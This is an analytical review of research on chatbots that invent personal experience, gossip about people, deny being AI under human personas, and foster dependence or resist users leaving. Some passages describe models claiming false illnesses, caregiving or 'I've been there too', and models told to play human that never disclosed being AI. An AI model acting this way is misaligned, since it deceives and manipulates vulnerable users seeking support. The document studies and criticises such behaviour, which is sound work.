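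Spreading true information about someone can harm them. Krueger and Osler describe a man in his thirties who had lost jobs and relationships because anyone who searched for his name could find out that he had spent a short time in prison as a juvenile. When the information is invented, the subject may suffer for something that never happened. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely said that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. It also cited a non-existent newspaper article accusing the legal scholar Jonathan Turley of groping students on a trip to Alaska that never took place. A companion agent that made up stories about real people to build rapport could do the same damage, though neither of these statements was made for that purpose.

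Krueger and Osler call gossip between machines "feral" because the usual checks on it are missing. A person who passes on a wildly implausible rumour risks losing the listener's trust, but when one chatbot's output ends up in another's training data, no listener is there to doubt it. Their evidence is again the case of Roose, whose bad reputation with chatbots probably began when developers trained new models on online discussions of his article. This inference is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can easily check it against the training data.

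Experiments on gossip can easily miss harm to the person being discussed, because researchers usually question only the listener. At Yale, the robot gossiped about the experimenter, who controlled it and knew exactly what it would say. The subject of real gossip usually doesn't know about it and can't correct it. The grandparents and grandchildren were better protected, since each was both a listener and a subject and had agreed to this.

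Gossip about a fictional person can't damage anyone's reputation as long as the listener can't mistake the character for a real person. No one is harmed if an exercise coach says that its invented friend Rosa skips her walk whenever it rains and then lies about it. But an invented story about "another user in your town" who stopped taking his insulin could lead the listener to suspect a neighbour.

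Listeners who think Rosa is real may also wonder what the coach tells Rosa about them. Krueger and Osler imagine someone discovering that their companion app has been gossiping about them, and suggest this could hurt as much as a friend's betrayal. A patient who suspected such gossip would have good reason not to mention missed tablets. A coach that didn't gossip might still not reassure such a patient, because people in the 14-day study worried about privacy whether or not the chatbot passed anything on.

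## Invented experience in the replies of current chatbots

People wrote every fragment of the Northeastern counsellor's past in advance. The software could repeat or reorder the fragments, but it couldn't add a divorce or a cancer diagnosis. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) notes that most mental health chatbots before LLMs had similar limits because they followed scripts or decision trees. An LLM chatbot can tell a user about a past that no developer has written or approved.

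A chatbot can also fit its invented past to what the user has just confided. Oh and colleagues' system invents people who share the user's worry. In their example, a user is under stress at work, and the chatbot replies that it remembers feeling overwhelmed at its own job a few years ago and that short outdoor walks helped. The system leaves blank any trait the user hasn't mentioned, so little in the profile is likely to seem out of place. Oh and colleagues warn that in mental health care or medical advice, feigned experience could make people trust a chatbot too much and delay seeking professional help.

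Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025), in *See You Later, Alligator*, had 58 people build a structure from plastic pipes, some of which an industrial robot arm fetched on request. The arm confirmed each request with a prewritten phrase. For half of the participants, it also made small talk generated by GPT-4o. One participant in this group asked whether it was the robot they saw when walking past a nearby archway. "Yes, that's likely me," it replied. "I'm often around here," although the model had no information about the location.

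The researchers hadn't written that answer, but they had asked the model to invent. They had given it some "fun facts" about the robot and told it to generate other information about itself from them. Participants who got the small talk reported much more rapport, but invented facts probably had little to do with it, since more than nine in ten of the robot's small-talk remarks were questions.

### Replies to people caring for someone with dementia

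The false claims matter more when the subject is illness. Synthetic lived experience is a chatbot's claim to have been through something it cannot have, such as illness or caregiving. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, June 2026) examined it in replies to people looking after a relative with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia.

The posts came from two online forums, Reddit's r/Alzheimers (1,000 posts and 12,429 comments) and the Alzheimer's Association's ALZConnected (10,277 posts and 79,663 comments). Three models answered every post: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model. The models had instructions to reply as a peer, following protocols that clinicians had validated.

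To see how real peers use personal stories, the researchers read 1,000 human replies, half from each forum, and sorted the stories into seven types. One reply could contain several.

| Type of story | Replies | What the writer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Care navigation | 257 | Explains how doctors, care homes or insurance worked in practice |
| Grief and emotional survival | 193 | Describes mourning someone who is still alive |
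| Advice through experience | 182 | Reports what the family tried and whether it helped |
| Shared experience | 160 | Describes a similar situation, so that the reader feels less alone |
| Normalisation and identity repair | 66 | Admits to guilt or anger, to ease the reader's shame |
| Boundary setting | 58 | Tells how they accepted that they couldn't cope alone |
| Warning | 47 | Recounts a mistake or an accident, such as one with a stove |

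Much of this is practical knowledge. One writer, for instance, had learned to ask a care home about its staffing and how it managed medication. Goel and colleagues read 637 of the models' replies and found plenty of reassurance but few such stories. The models tended to turn that kind of story into general advice, such as contacting a social worker.

GPT-4o-mini usually wrote about caregivers in general, for example "many caregivers share these feelings", while MedGemma mostly reflected the user's emotions back. Claims of experience were most visible in Llama's replies, which sometimes included "I've been in similar situations" or "I've been there too". Some replies used the more ambiguous "many caregivers have shared with me", which implies past conversations with caregivers but not personal experience of caring for a sick relative.

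Goel and colleagues report that some of the 637 replies contained a fabricated experience, but not how many. In their comparison of word use, first-person singular words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2 per cent of the words in human replies, 1.7 per cent in Llama's, 0.9 per cent in MedGemma's and 0.2 per cent in GPT-4o-mini's. Human replies also contained at least twice as much language about the past as any model's.

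These percentages are a poor guide to fabrication. "I'm sorry to hear that" raises the count without claiming any experience, and a false claim needs only one first-person singular word. If replies averaged 100 words, every Llama reply could include "I've been there too" within its 1.7 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's figure is more informative, because at the same length no more than about one reply in five could contain a first-person singular word.

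The researchers also couldn't check the human stories, and someone on a pseudonymous forum can invent a mother with dementia. But such a claim can be true only when a person makes it. The study doesn't show how caregivers react to these claims, since it didn't involve any caregivers directly. All three models are small, so the study also provides little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

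### Taking one reply apart

One of Llama's replies combined "I've been there too" with a suggestion to make mealtimes more engaging. Suppose a woman writes that her father has stopped eating properly and that she shouted at him over dinner. A fuller reply in the same style might be:

> That sounds exhausting, and losing your temper once doesn't make you a bad daughter. I've been there too. Eating together with the radio on helped us, so you could try that.

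The first sentence is the supportive part. It responds to her shame and is as reasonable coming from a program as from a neighbour. The second sentence is false. The third contains a suggestion that may well be good, and a report that it worked for a family that doesn't exist.

Without the false claims, the reply would be:

> That sounds exhausting, and losing your temper once doesn't make you a bad daughter. Many caregivers describe moments like this. You could try eating together with the radio on.

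This version keeps the reassurance and the suggestion but removes the apparent evidence that the radio helped somebody, which gave the advice unearned credibility. She may also feel less accompanied. Goel and colleagues think that an AI can provide some reassurance without claiming experience, but that the sense of being understood by someone who has "been there" depends much more on a real history. They didn't test either version on caregivers.

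### Therapist characters on a companion platform

In January 2026, two American consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, published *No license required*, a test of chatbots that people already use for emotional support. Hengesbach and Winters (2026) chose five characters on Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to. They searched for "therapy", "therapist" and "psychiatrist" and took the four most used general therapists and the most popular psychiatrist.

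One researcher held a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character. The researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who had recently switched antidepressants, from Lexapro to Prozac, and felt no better. The researcher used a prepared list of complaints to guide each conversation, including that the psychiatrist was "messing things up".

The cover of *No license required* shows a "chatbot therapist" telling the user, "I've lived pieces of this too," but doesn't identify the character or the message before it. A fuller example inside comes from a character labelled Therapist 3, which told the tester, "I've been there too – not exactly the same." It described taking a medication that everyone had called right but that didn't seem to fit, and said it had felt too broken for even the doctors to fix.

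Therapist 3's public description calls it "your virtual therapist" and mentions no illness. The model may therefore have made up a psychiatric history to match the tester's complaint, although the character's creator could have given it instructions that users don't see. Hengesbach and Winters present the passage as sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters or agrees with the user. An invented past is an effective way to agree because it presents the chatbot as another patient with the same complaint.

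Two other characters gave more obviously dangerous replies, offering plans for reducing the tester's Prozac dose after first warning against stopping the drug without a doctor. The published excerpts from those conversations contain no invented illness, so the test doesn't show that made-up experience led to the medical advice.

Transcripts like these can show that chatbots invent personal experience. Therapist 3, which had 3.4 million recorded interactions by mid-January 2026, claimed to have been a patient while talking to someone who presented as one. The screen displayed a notice to treat everything as fiction, but nothing in the claim itself indicated that it was fictional.

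The transcripts can't show how often characters invent a past. The two groups campaign for laws against chatbots that misrepresent their experience or qualifications, and they printed only excerpts of the conversations. A tester with a list of grievances may also draw out more sympathy than a typical user would. Even if the five characters had been a random sample and exactly one had invented a past, the true share that do so could be between about 1 in 200 and 7 in 10. Hengesbach and Winters say that the test isn't a comprehensive review.

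They checked privacy more systematically by asking all five characters, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" All five promised confidentiality, which Character.AI's terms don't provide. The test included no common question about personal experience, so it gives no similar count of characters that invented a past.

### Playing a role and answering by default

The caregiver study gave its models the role of a peer, and Character.AI's therapists are characters by design. Models behave very differently without a role. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested 16 openly available models under six different instructions. Each model had 50 conversations per instruction, with four questions about its expertise in each conversation, for a total of 19,200 replies. Another model judged whether each reply acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that it came from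 an AI.

| Role in the instructions | Replies that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Diep first asked the model how it had acquired its knowledge, a question that invites a life story. In the neurosurgeon role, the model acknowledged being an AI in only 3.8 per cent of its answers. Some answers described medical school and surgical training. Diep doesn't treat the other 96.2 per cent as fabrications, because that group also includes any vague answer that never mentions AI. The comparison between professions is also rough, because Diep tried only one wording for each. The neurosurgeon prompt described a renowned surgeon with 25 years of experience, so the model had to either repeat that biography or contradict its instructions.

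A second experiment showed that the models could often be truthful without giving up the role. With the original neurosurgeon instructions, the models acknowledged being an AI in 22.7 per cent of replies. Adding a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised this only to 26.2 per cent, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6 per cent. A developer who writes a coach's backstory can therefore change how the coach describes itself by adding one sentence, though not reliably.

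Instructions can also keep a chatbot from telling the truth when a user asks directly. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 with instructions to maintain a human persona. The researchers gave each model five challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", and repeated each one 20 times. None of the 300 replies disclosed that it came from an AI. A user who suspects that a coach's story is invented therefore can't rely on the coach to confirm it.

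Users often can't tell whether a chatbot has been given a role, because companies and creators write its instructions where users can't see them. On a companion app, a character may come with a human biography before the first message. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a review of such apps, notes that characters on Paradot have profiles with a job and a home city, much like dating profiles. Of the reviewers' 575 annotations, 171 concerned humanlike design, a category that includes references to a past in the physical world. The reviewers found 84 of these in what the models wrote and 67 in the apps' interfaces, and couldn't assign the other 20. The annotations record a new user's observations of the apps and don't measure how often each model invents a past.

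### Counting claims of human experience

A chatbot with no assigned role can still invent experience if the user invites it to. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents AnthroBench, a test that counts 14 humanlike behaviours, including claims of a personal history, such as childhood memories, and claims of having a family, friends or a body.

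Ibrahim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large in conversations with another model that simulated the user. Each conversation opened with one of 960 messages, such as a complaint about burnout followed by a question about what the chatbot most enjoyed as a child, and lasted five exchanges, which gave 4,800 replies per model. Three further models judged each reply, and a behaviour counted as present if two of them agreed.

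In one sample conversation, the simulated user gets anxious at parties and asks how the chatbot handles uncomfortable situations. The chatbot replies that it has found deep breaths helpful and steps outside when things get overwhelming, though nobody had instructed it to play a human. Its advice is ordinary and sensible, and it could have given the same advice without claiming personal experience.

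All four models showed humanlike behaviour mainly by expressing empathy and validation and using first-person pronouns. Claims of personhood, which include claims about personal history and relationships, were less common. In closer checks on GPT-4o and Mistral Large, they ranked third of four categories when the researchers excluded pronouns, ahead only of claims about having a body. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers train models to be friendly but to avoid mentioning a family or childhood.

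In the study, humanlike behaviours were most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first exchange, so a test with a single question would miss many of them. The test conversations lasted five exchanges, which is short compared with a month of daily coaching.

AnthroBench doesn't show how often models invent a past in ordinary use, because its opening messages are designed to draw out humanlike replies. *DarkBench* (2025) has a similar limitation. One of its prompts asks for the model's "go-to method for handling stress," and others test whether the model makes up stories about its social life or personal growth. A truthful chatbot has to reject the premise of such questions, which is harder than not volunteering a story.

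Work from 2026 still treats personal history as a separate category. *Not What, But How* (2026) checks replies to posts for references to the model's location, childhood or life events. *CompanionSim* (2026) contains about 2,100 simulated conversations covering 16 behaviours, one of which is describing past emotions, experiences or actions. The conversations come from a model instructed to produce each behaviour, so the frequency of a behaviour reflects the collection's design rather than how often any chatbot does it unprompted. The collection is more useful for seeing how invented history differs from other behaviours, such as simple validation.

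The most recent comparison of many widely used chatbots, *Deceptive Empathy in Large Language Model Responses to Suicide-Related Disclosures* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026), covers more than invented experience. It measures "deceptive empathy", meaning humanlike language that implies understanding, care or presence that the system can't offer. In February 2026, Keskin and colleagues submitted 20 high-risk posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, once each, to the free versions of eight systems, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three people then coded the replies for deceptive empathy.

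The coders judged that 96 of 159 replies (60.4 per cent) met the definition. A reply can meet it by implying that the chatbot cares, without inventing a past, so this figure doesn't measure how often chatbots claim to have been suicidal or to have lost someone to suicide. Such replies are also harder to classify than claims about a false childhood, and the coders' agreement before they discussed their differences was acceptable rather than high (0.66, where 1 is perfect).

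Systems varied widely around this average. Three produced deceptive empathy in every reply, one in none, and the other four in a little under half of their combined replies. This spread suggests that developers' choices make a large difference to how a chatbot presents itself to someone in danger. But the system with none had refused to respond to any of the 20 posts, so a perfect score on this measure doesn't mean that a suicidal person got a better reply.

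## Surveys, chat logs and trials on dependence

Listeners talked to the Northeastern counsellor more often when it told its stories as its own. More frequent use is usually welcome in a health coach, but in a companion app it could also be an early sign that someone is coming to depend on the app. A chatbot that can invent an illness or heartbreak on the spot to match the user's might hold people's attention better than a counsellor that reuses a few anecdotes.

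### Regular use and dependence

The Northeastern researchers distinguished engagement, which a user chooses, from addiction, which they defined as a recurring compulsion to do something despite harm to one's health, state of mind or social life. Counting conversations therefore can't show whether a person is engaged or addicted. A woman who talks to her exercise coach for five minutes every morning for a year is doing what its designers hoped. She would be dependent on it if she found it hard to cut down, or if it was harming her or taking the place of other people in her life.

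People can also need a coach without being dependent in this sense. Some of the FitTrack participants whose gains faded after the programme may have needed the daily check-in to keep walking, much as people need an alarm clock to get up.

Researchers mostly measure dependence by questionnaire. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines problematic use as use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. Suh and colleagues adapted a scale for ChatGPT that was based on earlier measures of problematic internet and smartphone use. The signs include preoccupation, lost sleep, hiding one's use from others, and turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety. They left out two of the original statements, about irritability without access and failed attempts to cut down, because a separate measure in their survey asked about similar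 experiences. Those two signs are among the closest to the ordinary meaning of dependence, so a high score on the remaining statements is weaker evidence of it.

Other researchers ask people about their feelings. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured emotional dependence as distress at being apart from a chatbot and a sense of needing it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had people rate how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. A contented user of a health coach might well feel a little sad too. For instance, most users of the friendlier Laura chose the warmer goodbye, though they had logged in no more often than other users.

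### Companionship on Character.AI

The most detailed survey of companion users is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University and Carnegie Mellon University. It included 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated 4,664 chat sessions. Participants rated six statements about their well-being, covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and belonging.

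The researchers measured companionship use in three ways, which gave very different estimates of how common it was. By all three measures, companionship use was associated with lower well-being.

| Sign of companionship use | How common it was | Link with well-being | Stronger with intense use? | Stronger with more self-disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named companionship as the main purpose | 11.8% of users | −0.48 (p < .001) | Yes (p = .014) | Yes (p = .002) |
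| Described a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of users | −0.32 (p < .001) | No (p = .93) | No (p = .19) |
| Had companionable conversations in the donated chats | 92.9% of donors, at least once | −0.27 (p = .004) | No (p = .14) | Not estimated |

The first link is moderate at most, because all the variables in that statistical model, including age, gender and relationship status, together accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in well-being.

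Among people who used chatbots mainly for purposes other than companionship, more intense use was associated with higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.30). Among those who mainly wanted companionship, it had almost no association with well-being (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The gap between the groups therefore widened with more intense use because heavy users with other purposes felt better than light ones. However, companionship users who told chatbots more about themselves reported lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30).

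People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more. However, the link between using chatbots for companionship and low well-being was no stronger among people with little human support (p = .51). Further tests suggested that any such effect was too small to matter.

None of this shows that companions make people unhappy. Someone whose marriage has just ended may feel worse and start looking for company in the same week. Three of the six well-being statements concern loneliness, support and belonging, so people with few friends would tend to score low before they opened the app. Distress could also explain the disclosure result, because people in distress have more of it to disclose. The survey covered only people who had used Character.AI for over a month, so it missed anyone who left sooner, whether they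 felt better or worse.

### Following users for a year

Following the same people over time can help to establish whether chatbot use or low well-being came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. How people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their later well-being, but it did have an indirect one. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the second survey spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being.

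The indirect links were small, with a difference of one standard deviation in use at the start corresponding to a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations in well-being a year later. The second half of the chain compares use, time with other people and well-being at a single moment, so it has the same weakness as the earlier survey. The heaviest users were less likely to return for the second survey, and the statistical correction for this relies on assumptions that the researchers could not fully check.

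By the second survey, 108 of the 439 respondents had stopped using Character.AI. People who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to have continued (odds ratio 1.03, p = .81). This is some evidence that companionship isn't especially hard to give up, although people who stopped may have moved to another app.

Suh and colleagues also followed 114 adults for a year, and their results suggest that why people use a chatbot matters more than how much they use it. Stronger self-reported motives of every kind, even the wish to learn or get work done, predicted more problematic use a year later. This link was explained mainly by people using AI to manage feelings and work through difficulties, and much less by how often they used it.

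Part of that result may come from the questionnaire itself, which counts relieving anxiety with a chatbot as a sign of problematic use. The study also measured problematic use only at the end, so it can't show that the motives came first. Some people may already have had the problem when they reported their motives.

### Trials with ordinary chatbots

Trials can separate the effect of a chatbot from the circumstances that lead people to use it. Over short periods, chatbots can help. *A Conditional Companion* cites a study in which AI companions eased loneliness as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching online videos. Suh and colleagues call this kind of relief temporary. It appears to be greatest when people feel heard by the chatbot.

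Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell very slightly. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change.

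Emotional dependence was lower with the expressive voice than with text (a coefficient of −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5). It was also lower with personal topics than with a free choice of topics (−0.06), although personal topics went with slightly more loneliness (0.03). These differences don't support a simple rule that more humanlike chatbots make people more dependent. The comparisons adjust for how long people talked, which may hide some of the voices' effect because the voices themselves made people talk longer.

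People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. But the researchers didn't assign that extra time, so someone who quarrelled with a friend in the second week could have talked to ChatGPT more and ended up lonelier because of the quarrel. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it (0.13), so a more trusted coach isn't necessarily safer, though the researchers measured trust only at the end.

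Suh and colleagues describe an earlier five-week experiment in which 89 people talked to a chatbot about personal struggles and other emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day. Another 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot and found it more empathetic, but neither group reported a measurable rise in dependence. This illustrates why attachment and dependence need separate measures.

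*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on participants' relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

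The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing invented stories. They altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, to produce five versions whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warm versions claimed lived experience, gradually disclosed more about themselves, joked, and simulated emotion. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy.

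The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the conversations were | +7.4 |
| How helpful they were | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot between conversations | +2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
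| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging at the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Participants' sadness about parting rose, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version. Kirk and colleagues suggest that claims of lived experience and displays of emotion may put people off when they are too blatant, but they didn't test this separately.

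The researchers classified 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency because these participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would fit this profile (one-sided p = .025). "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because someone who felt a little sadder each Friday and a little more bored each day could qualify without ever having tried to stop using the chatbot.

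The trial gives good evidence that a warm manner can increase attachment without improving health. Its estimates for emotional and social health are precise enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm over four weeks, but they are less informative about rare cases. If one user in a hundred became severely dependent, a trial of 2,000 people would include about 20 of them, too few to change the average much.

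In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach, randomly assigning 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (p = .03) and led people to socialize more in person. It had no significant effect on mood or broader well-being. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the break, those assigned to the longer break were still less lonely.

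Most participants used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks, so the result isn't evidence about companions. Some asked friends and colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot, which suggests that AI can displace other people without any pretence of friendship. The trial admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

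### From a work question to reliance

Averages don't show how an individual comes to rely on a chatbot. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks.

Most participants had started with practical tasks, such as drafting emails or planning an assignment. Later they asked about something personal, often because therapy was too expensive or they didn't want to burden a friend again. The chatbot answered at once and didn't seem to judge them, so they told it more. They began to expect it to be there and to continue from where they had stopped. One participant couldn't remember how this had begun, and said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening."

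For some, the chatbot then became part of daily life. Diary sessions lasted from 15 minutes to four hours, sometimes with the chatbot open in the background while people cooked or worked. People used it to calm ordinary worries and to review conversations with a partner or therapist. One man who had regularly spent hours with it noticed what he called withdrawal when he cut down, and thought of his use as an addiction. His account describes difficulty stopping, which a high closeness score does not measure.

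The interviews can't show how often practical use leads to reliance, because the researchers chose people who already used chatbots for support. Not every participant went through all these stages, and several set limits or told their chatbot to disagree with them more. Many also said their chatbot had helped them, and for someone without a therapist or a friend to call, the alternative might have been no support.

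A health coach could follow the same path. A user might ask about sore knees, then about sleeping badly, and then about the divorce that keeps him awake. An invented story about the coach's own divorce might encourage him to confide in return, so that he brings up his divorce sooner. But Vecchione and colleagues' participants mainly credited the chatbots' constant availability and lack of judgement, which a chatbot can offer without an invented past.

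### Leaving a companion, and losing one

Some participants had trouble ending a conversation. One told the chatbot to stop asking questions, and it still replied, promising not to bother them. Another told it, "Stop trying to make me continue talking to you." A third had learned that character chatbots manipulate users who say goodbye, and began to avoid those platforms. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 follow-up also lists emotional appeals and attempts to prolong conversations among the behaviours earlier research found in companions.

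Vecchione and colleagues treat the difficulty of ending a conversation as a way of retaining users. The interviews are better evidence that users find it hard to leave than that anyone intended this, since a model may end every answer with a question because its training rewarded answers that seemed helpful. A useful test would compare how long people stay after a plain goodbye and after a pleading one, and whether they're glad they stayed. In Fang and colleagues' trial, an automated check found that the expressive voice ignored users' boundaries in 14 per cent of its messages, compared with 3 per cent for text. The researchers suspect that some of these cases were interruptions, which are common in speech. Despite the higher rate, people with the expressive voice reported less dependence.

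Coaches use retention tactics too. The Northeastern researchers recommended cliffhangers, which work like the unfinished story of the sister's race. A cliffhanger lets the listener leave for the day, unlike a chatbot that objects when the listener tries to leave. But it could still become a problem for someone who wants to stop using the coach altogether and keeps returning for the ending.

The opposite problem arises when a user loses a companion. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study had spent months building a romantic partner on ChatGPT. He said that OpenAI's changes to the GPT-4o model had "lobotomized" her, and that she now refused subjects they used to discuss freely. He tried to recreate her on another platform, but described the result as "a xerox of a Xerox". He was distressed even though he had known throughout that she wasn't real.

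Replika users also felt intense loss and emotional harm when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship, according to research described in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026). The paper also describes a group whom other researchers call "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher for problematic use. For these people, companions may both relieve loneliness and create dependence.

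Users' distress at a loss shows that a developer can hurt them by changing a product they are attached to. It doesn't prove that the earlier use was harmful, since people also grieve for pets and for friends who were good for them. Developers have more to preserve when a coach has a detailed past, because an update that alters or removes the sister's race could make a familiar character seem like a stranger.

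### Testing whether the stories cause dependence

No published study appears to isolate invented stories as a cause of dependence. Kirk and colleagues' warm versions differed from the cold ones in at least six ways, and claims of lived experience were only one of them. The 2009 trial varied only whose life the stories described, but it measured how often people talked to the counsellor, not whether they could stop.

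A suitable trial could build on that design by giving every participant the same LLM coach, with the same warmth and advice. One group would hear stories that the coach presented as its own past. A second would hear the same stories about a character introduced as fictional, and a third would have conversations of equal length without stories. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the coach claiming to have lived the stories, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of storytelling itself.

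The researchers would need to measure dependence, including failed attempts to cut down and time spent with other people, before the trial and every month during it. After several months, they could switch the coach off for a week, with advance warning and human support available, and record how people managed. They should also recruit some people who are lonely or already use companions, because they would learn least about these people from a trial of the general public.

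Such a trial would have to be large. The results that Kirk and colleagues report imply that the relationship-seeking versions raised the share of people with the dependency profile from roughly 21 to 25 per cent, or by about 4.3 percentage points before rounding. The number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 × 0.79 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.043² ≈ 1,500.

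If invented experience accounted for half of the increase, each group would need about 6,000 people. Measuring dependence with a graded score would require fewer people, because the score would also reflect changes too small to move someone from one category to another.

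## Disclosure rules and truthful alternatives to invented stories

To remove the falsehood from a coach's stories, a developer can have the coach make clear that it is a machine, tell stories that happened to real people, or talk about itself as a program. Lawmakers have mostly required labels, which can correct what users believe about the coach but leave the story unchanged.

### Telling users that the coach is a machine

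Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues tested how much a chatbot's introduction alone affects what people disclose to it, in an experiment described by Dolan (2025) in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. Twenty-two adults each talked to two chatbots, in random order, about topics such as health, work and personal goals. Both chatbots followed the same script, but the researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam.

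People wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. They rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it. Trust ratings did not differ significantly.

Most participants suspected that both were chatbots, so Laban concludes that the introduction had its effect without deceiving people. That may be right, but with only 22 participants, a few who did believe in Sam could have produced much of the difference. Someone who only suspects they are talking to a program may also write as if a person could be reading. The introductions also differed in more than the AI label, since one chatbot had a human name and the other had something like a serial number. The experiment did not test a chatbot called Sam with an honest AI label, which is the version a developer would most want to know about.

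*Attitudes towards AI counseling* gives some idea of how people react when they learn the truth later. Its researchers told 55 people that their counsellor was human and another 55 that it was an AI. The first group rated the counsellor's support 7.12 on average, then 6.61 after learning that it came from an AI (p < .001). People who had known from the start rated it 6.34, not significantly different from 6.61 (p = .41). There was therefore no sign that the false introduction led to lower ratings of the chatbot than an honest one. But participants gave these ratings straight after the chat, and someone who had confided in a supposed person for months might react more strongly.

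A chatbot may still help people when it is honestly labelled as an AI. People who knew it was an AI reported less stress about their problem afterwards (5.91, down from 6.45, p = .03), though the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall the chatbot caused. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, closeness also grew under an AI label, though to a lower level.

Labels may matter less as people get used to chatbots. In an experiment on political persuasion reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98 per cent of the people who saw no label knew that they had talked to a chatbot, compared with 99 per cent of those who saw one. Almost 30 per cent of the people who saw no label reported having seen one.

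The same experiment found that people were harder to persuade when a notice told them the chatbot was trying to persuade them, which they might not have known. A comparable notice for a health coach would read "This coach's stories about itself are made up." Users who see only "This is an AI" have to work that out for themselves, and some may assume the stories came from a real trainer. Researchers don't appear to have tested such a notice with a health coach.

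*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that an AI system state what it is whenever a user asks directly. Users would get the information when they had doubts, without interruptions the rest of the time. But the proposal depends on people thinking to ask and on models answering truthfully, which they often fail to do when their instructions give them a human persona. It also covers only the chatbot's identity, and a user who already knows that the coach is an AI would need a truthful answer to a different question, such as "Did anyone really have that operation?"

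### Reminders during a conversation

Some laws require chatbots to remind users during long conversations that they are talking to a chatbot. In a February 2026 opinion paper, American researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo questioned whether these reminders prevent attachment. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to and grow attached anyway (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*).

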